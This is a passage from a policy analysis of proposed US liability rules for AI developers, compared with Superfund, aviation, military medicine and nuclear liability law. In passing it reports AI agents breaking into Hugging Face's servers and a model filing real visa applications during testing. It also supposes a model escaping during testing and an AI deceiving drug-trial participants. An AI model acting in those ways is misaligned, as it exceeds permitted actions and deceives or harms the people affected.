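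The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. Durbin, like Lummis, argues that unpredictable liability is bad for business as well as for victims, but he would make the rules clearer by confirming that developers are liable. He also differs from Lummis on safety rules. If a product broke one, a court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complied, the court could consider that as evidence, but compliance would not be a safe harbour because the developer could still lose.

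Two parts of the bill closely resemble Superfund. Under one, a deployer that uses a product as the developer intended could normally have the case against it dismissed, but it might have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Suppose a clinic uses an unmodified chatbot whose defect does $3 million of harm, and the developer has gone bankrupt. The clinic could owe the whole $3 million and have only a worthless claim against the developer. It would be in much the same position as Dunn at the plating works, except that the clinic chose the chatbot.

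The rule would give deployers a reason to buy from developers that can pay damages or carry insurance, which would help victims. It would also put start-ups at a disadvantage and could deter small clinics from using helpful tools. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits before offering their products in the country, so US courts could reach more of them.

The bill also resembles Superfund in being retroactive. It would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm had already happened. A claimant would generally have four years from discovering the harm and its cause. Retroactivity could help families whose children died before Congress acted, but it can't make developers' past decisions any safer. A developer could reasonably object that it had no chance to adjust its product, price or insurance to the new liability.

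The bill would also cancel contract terms that waive or unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI, so developers would be less able to pass the risk to customers. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for legislators to adopt. As its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), explains, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

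- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid;
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

The harm could come from a single event or build up over any 12 months, so a hundred separate deaths linked to one model in a year might count as a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The institute argues that they cannot realistically do so when the developer holds the evidence. It also argues that building frontier AI should be treated like blasting and other activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. Deployers, users and universities would be exempt.

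The model bill's thresholds are very close to those in SB 3444, but the two bills would have opposite effects. The table compares what a developer would owe if an autonomous agent hacked into factories and wrecked their machinery. In this example, the developer was the only party at fault, was not reckless, followed its published protocol, and can pay. The table leaves out product liability claims.

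| | Careless developer, $900 million of damage | Careless developer, $1.1 billion | Careful developer, $900 million | Careful developer, $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law alone | $900 million | $1.1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| With SB 3444 | $900 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| With the model bill | $900 million | $1.1 billion | Nothing | $1.1 billion |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer would be better off if its agent did another $200 million of damage. This result would be hard to defend in court to the owners of the factories. The model bill also has a sharp threshold, but the amount a developer owed would never fall as the harm grew.

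Even under strict liability, a developer worth $20 billion could not pay in full for a $100 billion disaster. The model bill would make all the frontier developers in an AI model's history jointly and severally liable, so a richer company might cover part of the gap. The developers could then divide the damages according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

The most contentious part concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For five years after release, the original developer would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by its own model or by modified versions. This would give a developer good reason to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, because it can't recall the model later. It could also discourage developers from releasing open models. Bessent, who, like the institute, believes in liability, told the same House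 committee that he wanted more American open-source models to compete with China's.

As a model bill, it has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

### The CLAIM Act and other responses to rogue agents

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft covers AI agents and sets no minimum amount of harm. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties, such as Hugging Face after the July break-in, to sue developers.

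According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs would not have to prove intent, which is a problem for LASST in its suit against OpenAI. But a developer could have to pay for harm caused by a customer's reckless instruction to its agent, unless the final bill addressed this.

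Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a milder rule. Their bill would make a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities, so a careful developer would have a defence. Other senators have discussed going further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by members of both parties to create civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

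### Relief for companies that report incidents

The White House has been trying to find out what AI systems are doing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practice form the model was supposed to fill in had failed to load. None of the applications went through.

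A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The task force called this an obligation but named no penalties in its statement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

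In November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly feared that the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. The exact terms are uncertain because Emergent is a software company, and its article relies on an unnamed official and gives inconsistent dates for the meeting.

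Regulatory liability means penalties from government agencies. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $10 million of damage, and the developer reports it. A federal agency that would have fined the developer $1 million might now waive the fine. The hospital could still sue for the $10 million, and a state attorney general could also sue if the developer had broken state law. SB 3444 would do almost the reverse, since it would block victims' claims over the largest disasters but would not stop a federal agency from fining the developer.

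Like EPA's 1995 promise to lenders, the relief does not block private lawsuits. It might work less well for AI companies, because a report could help claimants prove their case, so a developer's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible. Congress could address this by limiting how claimants use the reports in court, without giving the developer immunity for the harm itself.

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at firms that develop, deploy or use AI. These programmes are the internal systems that companies use to prevent and detect lawbreaking. A good programme may help a company under criminal investigation, but it does not bar a victim's claim for damages.

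### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan to introduce bills clarifying when AI companies are liable for harm and others requiring independent tests of advanced systems. Trahan intends to pursue both. Unpassed federal bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so someone would have to reintroduce the RISE and AI LEAD Acts.

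President Trump could veto any bill that passes, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could instead attach a liability provision to one of the routine bills Congress must pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thought the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could change minds.

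Liability bills probably have better prospects than bills requiring testing, since Bessent and Sacks have argued for liability as the alternative to new rules. But they were defending existing law, and making developers pay even when they have been careful would go much further. A bill with a reasonable-care standard and a Republican sponsor, such as Hawley and Murphy's, looks more likely to pass than the CLAIM draft. A federal exemption for developers looks unlikely, because the Treasury Secretary opposes one and the incoming majority plans to move in the opposite direction.

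Congress could also override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it to replace them with a national policy, PPC Land reports. SB 3444 would stop applying if there were overlapping federal rules, while the AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections for victims.

The table compares the proposals. The first four would limit liability and the last four would extend or clarify it.

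| Proposal | Who it protects or exposes | Harms | Main condition | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protects developers | Errors while licensed professionals use AI | Publish and update documents; no recklessness | A court, after the harm | Not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects frontier developers | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Publish a protocol and test summary; no intent or recklessness | A court, after the harm | In committee in April 2026 |
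| California SB 813 | Protects certified developers | Injury and property damage | Hold a certificate | Private bodies approved by the state | Stalled |
| Task force's advice | Protects firms that report incidents | Federal regulatory penalties only | Report voluntarily | Federal agencies | Advice to agencies, November 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Exposes developers and some deployers | Harm from AI products | Claimant proves carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | A court | Not passed |
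| Model bill | Exposes frontier developers | Catastrophes above set thresholds | Claimant proves the model caused the harm | A court | Template for legislators |
| CLAIM Act | Exposes developers | Harm caused by AI agents | Reasonable care is no defence | A court | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Exposes developers | Harm from models' hacking abilities | Developer failed to set reasonable limits | A court | Proposed |

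## What happened when makers in other industries were shielded from suits?

Brownfields law mostly protected people who had not created the hazard, whereas a safe harbour for AI developers would protect the firm that built the system and could have made it safer. The lenders and parent companies whose relief from liability led to more pollution are a closer match, but they usually don't run the factory themselves. The makers of small aircraft, military doctors, and the owners of nuclear reactors have more direct control over a risk, and all three groups have had some protection from lawsuits in the US.

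### Lawsuits over old aircraft

General aviation means all civil flying except by commercial airlines. Its aircraft last for decades, and by the early 1990s a maker could be sued over almost anything it had ever built, including planes from the 1930s. *Remembering GARA* (2024), a history of the period in the trade publication AIN, reports that yearly deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to 1,300 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in the 1980s, and Piper was bankrupt by 1991.

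The U.S. Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*. It bars lawsuits against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 passenger seats if the accident happens more than 18 years after the plane's first delivery. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The law still allows a claim if:

- the maker knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, or withheld required information from it, and this contributed to the harm;
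- the victim was not on board;
- the victim was on board to receive emergency treatment;
- the maker had given a written warranty that covers the claim.

A family whose house is hit by an old plane can therefore still sue. The law mainly took rights away from people who had chosen to fly, and pilots' associations lobbied hard for it because they were worried about makers leaving the industry. Many people harmed by AI did not choose to use it. Hugging Face, for example, was not a user of the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers.

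The 18-year limit also gave makers much more relief for past designs than for future ones. Suppose a new plane will fly for 40 years and its maker expects claims to average $1,000 a year. At 7 percent interest, the maker would need about $13,300 today to cover all 40 years and about $10,100 to cover the first 18. The limit therefore cuts the expected cost of claims by only about a quarter, and the maker still has good reason to design the plane well. For a plane that was already 18 years old in 1994, the law removed nearly all the remaining liability long after the design was finished.

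### What owners and pilots did differently

This makes the law a good test of how users behave when they can no longer sue. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that a plane was less likely to have an accident once its maker was exempt. Tabarrok put the fall at 13.6 percent in a 2013 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

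In an earlier version of the study, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law. They allowed for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from 7.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 planes. The fall was almost the same when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. They also repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no fall.

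They attribute the fall to a reduction in moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident. After the law, owners retired old planes sooner. Night flying fell by about two-thirds, though from a low level, and the data on it cover only the first two years.

Precautions were harder to measure because only accident records list them, and planes that crash may be less well looked after than others. Helland and Tabarrok therefore studied accidents that the FAA blamed entirely on the weather, which should involve a more typical mix of planes. In these accidents, exempt planes were more likely to have had an inspection in the past year, and their crews were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan.

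Pilots already risked their lives, so it is a little odd that losing the right to sue would make them more careful. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and they nearly disappeared, a result the researchers themselves thought was too large. According to Tabarrok's summary of the 2012 version, major accidents without a mechanical failure fell as well. Some owners may also have flown old planes less because new ones were becoming available again. That could explain part of the fall in 1994, but it is a less convincing explanation for the similar fall as individual planes turned 18.

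The study shows that users can become more careful, provided they know how to reduce the risk. Pilots have training, a licence and a regulator that publishes safety information. A hospital might likewise check an AI tool more thoroughly if it could not sue the developer, but a teenager using a chatbot is much less able to protect himself. Helland and Tabarrok warn that consumers in less regulated industries might not respond as pilots did. Their study also does not show how a maker behaves when it is exempt from the start.

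### Did aircraft production recover?

Production recovered, but only partly. Cessna was making its popular 172 again at a new plant less than three years after the law, according to AOPA, the main US pilots' association. Piper returned to the market in 1995 after reorganising. Cessna's chief lawyer estimated in 1997 that the company was facing fewer than half as many new lawsuits a year as it had in the five years before the law.

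GAO's *General Aviation* (2001) reviewed the industry for Congress. According to Aviation Week's *Product Liability Reform Credited With Industry Upturn*, the review supported the industry's claim that liability reform was the biggest factor in its rebound. But FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* adds that the number of active pilots kept falling, and that high prices and declining interest in flying were still holding the industry back. Strong economic growth in the late 1990s would also have helped sales of expensive planes under any liability rule.

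Makers delivered 3,230 planes in 2025, according to AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025*. That is well over twice the 1993 figure but less than a fifth of the 1979 figure, although the counts may not cover exactly the same makers. Liability was probably a serious obstacle to production, but it cannot explain most of the drop since 1979.

Before the law, lawsuits may have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that makers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. By their estimate, owners kept flying older planes as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. The 90 percent figure seems too high, because it leaves little room for any other cause of the slump. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to AI if fear of lawsuits kept a safer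 system off the market and left people using a more dangerous one.

Aircraft makers have other reasons to be careful. The FAA must certify a design before planes built to it can enter normal service, and makers remain liable for the first 18 years. No federal agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release. Developers also replace most models within a few years, so a shield that started after 18 years would hardly help them. One that started much earlier could do harm by giving developers less reason to fix or switch off old models that they still run on their own servers.

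### Patients who cannot sue their doctors

Unlike the maker of an old aircraft, a doctor can still change what they do in response to a liability rule while treating the patient. Doctors who fear lawsuits may practise defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves. Such doctors do too much, unlike the banks that lent too little because they feared Superfund liability.

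Active-duty patients in the US Military Health System cannot sue for careless treatment at a military hospital, but their families and retired personnel can. Anyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to estimate what happens when doctors have no liability. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and the study concentrated on hospital inpatients, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that first published the study.

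The table shows how the comparison works, using invented average costs for a hospital stay.

| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patients | $9,500 (cannot sue) | $10,200 (can sue) | $700 less |
| Families and retired personnel | $10,600 (can sue) | $10,800 (can sue) | $200 less |

Families and retired personnel can sue in both places, so their $200 difference must have some other cause, such as how military hospitals are run. If that cause also saves $200 on an active-duty patient, the remaining $500 of the $700 difference is due to the lack of liability. That is 5 percent of the $10,000 these stays would otherwise have cost.

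Frakes and Gruber found a difference of about 5 percent. They found a similar effect when the military closed some of its hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals where they could sue. Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower for patients who could not sue. Their deaths and readmissions were not measurably higher.

This is the clearest test of over-caution in any of these industries because it measures both the cost of the extra care and its benefit to patients. Patients who could sue received more care and apparently did no better. The bankers' surveys showed that lenders refused loans, but not whether those loans were worth making.

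The result is still uncertain. Active-duty patients are mostly young and healthy, so few die whatever their doctors do, and a missed cancer might take years to show up in the figures. Military doctors also usually earn a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering tests than doctors whose income depends on testing. On the other hand, doctors who treat both kinds of patient may follow the same habits with each, which would make the measured effect too small.

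Low spending in military hospitals isn't always a sign of efficiency either. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023) found in *Public and Private Options in Practice* that women who gave birth in civilian hospitals received slightly more care and had notably better outcomes. This doesn't contradict the liability result, because the two studies measure different things, but it means military hospitals are not a model of how much care is enough.

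The saving is also modest. The interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* cites the 5 percent figure as a reason to think that defensive medicine has only a limited effect on US health spending.

Doctors who face no lawsuits still need a licence, answer to their superiors and see the patients they might harm, and those on a salary earn nothing extra by skipping a test. AI developers need no licence, and they save time and money by testing less. The military result would apply to AI only if developers were running many safety tests that made no difference, and the states suing OpenAI allege the opposite.

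### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

Of the three cases, nuclear power's liability limit is the most like a shield against claims over AI disasters, because reactor owners control the risk and the limit applies to future accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities and reactor suppliers would not build commercial plants without such a limit. The Act's authority to cover new reactors now runs until the end of 2065.

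The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how accident liability works for large nuclear reactors. The owner must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, which brings the total available for one accident, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

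| Damage to the public | Site's insurance pays | Owners pay per reactor | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $84 billion |

Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

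Victims get two protections in return for the limit. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, and the money for claims does not depend on whether the owner is solvent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and no US accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance.

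A very large nuclear accident could cause more damage than the US liability limit would cover. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar US accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

### How large is the subsidy?

The limit saves owners the cost of insuring against larger accidents. Some of the industry's defenders have denied that this is a subsidy, since no accident has ever reached the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes rejected this argument in a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wrote that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

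Its size is much harder to establish. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used what owners paid for their limited insurance to estimate what full cover might cost. Their estimates went up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error and got a figure about a tenth as large.

Heyes later said he trusted neither his own estimate nor the other one. Both assume that insurers know the true odds of a disaster and charge accordingly, but nobody knows those odds. He guessed 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a range that mainly shows how uncertain he was. For a large reactor, even the low end is about $40 million a year, and the high end is over $2 billion.

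The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated the subsidy by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the damage it would do, instead of using premiums. The result was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The published figures are not quite consistent. The paper describes an accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in every 100 million years, which works out at only $15,000 a year. The office relied on accident studies from 1982 and 1990 and warned against treating its result as precise.

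These estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, and none is reliable enough to settle the dispute. Even a small subsidy can weaken an owner's incentive to take care, because the owner's liability is the same for a $20 billion accident as for a $200 billion one. Heyes argued that a government that wants to support nuclear power should give the industry cash instead of limiting its liability.

### What keeps reactor owners careful?

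Nobody has measured how much the limit weakens care. In a Canadian court case about a similar law, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the law must make accidents more likely, but that he could not say by how much.

Nuclear plant owners still have a lot to lose from an accident, even with the limit on their liability. An accident could destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and the owner would have to clean up the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for that work. Because every owner shares the bill for a large accident, each has a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. An AI developer whose agent wrecks a factory would still have its model and its data centres, and it would not automatically share the cost of a rival's accident.

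Regulation matters even more when liability is limited. Reactor owners need a licence to build and operate, and inspectors check their plants. Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued new regulations for licensing advanced reactors, in response to a 2024 law and President Trump's orders of May 2025. In March 2026 the commission also approved a leaner inspection programme, according to the American Nuclear Society. Inspectors may miss more problems as a result, and the liability limit gives owners less reason to find those problems themselves.

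The US has no comparable licensing or inspection system for AI developers, yet Illinois SB 3444 would remove their liability for many disasters without requiring them to buy insurance or contribute to a fund for victims.

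## Would a safe harbour for AI developers cut over-caution or shift risk to the public?

Limiting AI developers' liability could help the public if fear of lawsuits is keeping useful systems off the market. It could also make people who never agreed to the risk pay for harm that a more careful developer would have prevented.

### How well does the brownfields comparison fit?

| | Buyer or lender on a brownfield | AI developer | Effect on the case for a safe harbour |
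|---|---|---|---|
| When the danger arises | Usually before they arrive | With each new release | Against |
| Part in creating it | Usually none | Designs and trains the system | Against, less so for misuse by others |
| Inspection | Established tests of soil and water | Tests that can miss dangerous behaviour | Against |
| Remedy | A cleanup, at a price | A patch for some systems, nothing for some harms | Against for the worst harms |
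| Who else can pay | The polluter or the fund | Perhaps a deployer or a criminal | Against |
| Clarity of the law | Poor before 1996 and 2002 | Poor | For |
| Effect of liability on investigation | Some had a reason not to look | Some have a reason not to look | For |

The waste under the plating works was there long before Evans arrived, so protecting her could not have caused it. An AI developer, by contrast, decides how much risk to take every time it releases or changes a model. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who supports a safe harbour, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers update their models almost weekly. Old open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to buried waste, since nobody can recall them. Immunity for a model released years ago would not make that model more dangerous, but the developer might expect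 the same treatment for its next one.

The difference between a maker and a bystander is less clear when someone else alters a model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient who then gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect such carelessness. That seems right, and it is much narrower relief than protecting developers from claims about their own mistakes.

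A bigger difficulty is that AI models are harder to inspect than land. A consultant who suspects solvents at a plating works knows where to drill and what to test for, but nobody can find out as reliably what a model might do. Ball accepts that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues add that many developers reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to check their safety claims. The legal research institute LawAI calls safe harbours for AI companies "a risky strategy" because the size of the risks and the value of the precautions are both uncertain.

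Contractors usually know how to remove or contain polluted soil, though it can be expensive. An AI developer can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve every copy of an open-weight model or bring back someone who has died. Because some harms can't be undone, there is a strong argument against immunity for disasters. The argument is much weaker against relief for ordinary financial losses, which money can repair.

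With Evans protected, EPA could still bill Cole, and the fund could pay if Cole was bankrupt. People harmed by AI have no such fund. If the developer were immune, they could sue a careless deployer or a criminal who had misused the system, though the criminal might be impossible to find.

The best argument for copying brownfields law is that it encourages investigation. Ramakrishnan expects fear of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them. After the Fleet Factors ruling, banks had a similar reason to ignore leaking drums. The 2002 law, by contrast, protected buyers only if they investigated the site.

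### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an agent that finds security flaws in software. Releasing it would earn the developer $4 million and bring other people $3 million in benefits from safer data. But a criminal might use the agent to shut down a hospital group's computers, which would do $100 million of harm. The chance of this is 10 percent if the developer takes no special care, and 4 percent if it spends $1 million on checking customers' identities and watching for attacks.

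A careful release produces $7 million of benefits, costs $1 million in precautions and causes $4 million of expected harm, so its net value to society is $2 million. A careless release produces the same benefits without the precautions, but its expected harm is $10 million, so its net value is minus $3 million.

If the developer has to pay for all the harm, even a careful release leaves it $1 million worse off, so it releases nothing. This over-caution happens because the developer would bear all the costs but receive only part of the benefits. The table shows what happens under other rules, in millions of dollars.

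| Rule | Developer's choice | Developer | Victims | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm | No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immune whatever it does | Careless release | +4 | −10 | +3 | −3 |
| Immune if it publishes documents | Careless release | +4 | −10 | +3 | −3 |
| Immune if a reliable inspector confirms its care | Careful release | +3 | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| Liable only if careless, with no mistakes by courts | Careful release | +3 | −4 | +3 | +2 |

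The third row leaves out the small cost of writing the documents. The developer could publish an honest statement that it does not check its customers and still be immune, so it has no reason to spend the $1 million. It might lose some sales by publishing this, but not from the hospital group, which is not a customer.

Verified care gives a much better result for society, but victims still bear an expected loss of $4 million. If the attack happens, the hospital group loses $100 million and cannot recover any of it from the developer. The $3 million gain may go to entirely different people.

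The last row shows that ordinary negligence law could do as well as the best safe harbour, provided courts can tell careful developers from careless ones. A safe harbour helps only if courts often get this wrong or developers expect them to. In this example, the careful developer would go ahead unless it expected a court to wrongly find it negligent more than 75 percent of the time.

That threshold is much lower for a developer that keeps little of the value it creates. If its profit were $1.5 million and other people gained $5.5 million, a one-in-eight chance of being wrongly blamed would be enough to stop the release. The economic case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest for cheap or free tools that benefit many people.

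Immunity can also allow releases that should not happen. If other people gained only $0.5 million from the agent, even a careful release would leave society $0.5 million worse off. Full liability would prevent that release, but under the safe harbour a developer whose care had been verified would go ahead, because it would not have to pay for the remaining harm.

### The case for protecting certified developers

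Ball's plan is meant to produce the verified care in the fourth row. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and each developer could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a member in tort over other people's misuse of its models, unless the member had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

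Under Ball's proposal, developers would remain liable for their own use of their models, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. The shield would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. People who lose money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, even though the fraud depended on its network. Ball thinks a court could treat almost any misuse of a generally intelligent system as foreseeable. He also worries that victims will sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball argues that if a customer had done harm with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

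He adds that lawsuits are an inefficient way to help victims. Only about half of the compensation reaches them, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a simpler way to pay victims, but not for immunity on its own, because an immune developer pays them nothing.

Ball's own paper reveals a weakness in the telephone comparison. He lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. A developer can therefore do far more about misuse than a phone company can about fraud, and in this respect is closer to a bank that can inspect its borrower's tanks.

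Ramakrishnan takes a position between full liability and immunity. He thinks it would be absurd to hold a developer liable because a hacker learned to program from its model. But he calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "indefensible". Courts can already reject unreasonable negligence claims early. For example, they have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have a driving licence.

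Ball's plan would let developers choose lenient certifiers, a weakness it shares with the original SB 813. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to the way banks once chose credit-rating agencies that approved their risky securities. Ball answers that the government could shut down a negligent certifier, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

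This would help, but a government might hesitate to use such a drastic penalty against a certifier that covered most of the industry. Weil also points out that the government would need a lot of expertise to judge the certifiers' work. The main argument for private certifiers is that governments lack that expertise.

The scheme is voluntary, and a developer could leave at any time by giving up its liability shield. Ball's *Putting private governance into action*, published in Hyperdimensional, calls the arrangement "all upside" for developers. The freedom to leave is less attractive for the public, because a developer could withdraw when it expected to fail an audit.

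Ball suggests weaker versions of the shield. It could cover only smaller harms, such as those below $500 million of property damage. Above that level, a certified developer could lose its protection altogether, or a court could presume that it had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. This design is better than Illinois SB 3444, which would protect developers from only the largest claims, because it keeps developers liable where carelessness could do the most damage.

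The presumption could also apply to claims of every size. The hospital group in the example could still win by proving that the developer had stopped watching for attacks after its audit. Connecticut is trying a similar approach. According to Weil, a law it passed in 2026 lets the state approve up to five certifiers for a pilot, and their certificates would help companies in court without making them immune.

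Two recent state laws have weakened the argument that developers need immunity as a reward for accepting audits. A separate Illinois law, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers. California's SB 813, which had stalled earlier, became law in amended form that September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the California law's framework for independent verification and does not mention protection from lawsuits.

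Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They signed without any federal shield. Because the commitment is voluntary, it is weaker evidence that audits will happen than the Illinois law is.

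### The case for making developers pay for risk

Weil would expand developers' liability instead of limiting it with a safe harbour. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that the main problem with frontier AI is that developers create risks for other people and do not pay for them. Strict liability would make them pay without a court having to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology. He thinks it would also encourage them to invent better precautions, whereas negligence law usually requires only well-established ones.

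Strict liability cannot deter a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns. Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would be $10 million in total. If a jury found that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

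The calculation depends heavily on the 0.2 percent estimate. If the jury thought the chance was 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2 percent they would rise to $20 billion. Weil accepts that these estimates are difficult but argues that regulators have to make them too, and with less information, because they must decide before the system has failed. Courts would also have to change their approach, because they usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are wary of awards far above ordinary compensation, such as the 200-to-1 ratio in this example.

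Near misses also have to be common enough for Weil's approach to work well, as he acknowledges. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit, their developers would on average pay for only a tenth of the catastrophic risk.

He would address over-caution by subsidising the benefits instead of excusing the harm. In the worked example, a $2 million subsidy would turn the careful developer's expected loss of $1 million into an expected gain of $1 million. The agent would reach the market, and the developer, if solvent, would pay the hospital group in full after an attack. Taxpayers would pay the $2 million, but they would know the amount in advance.

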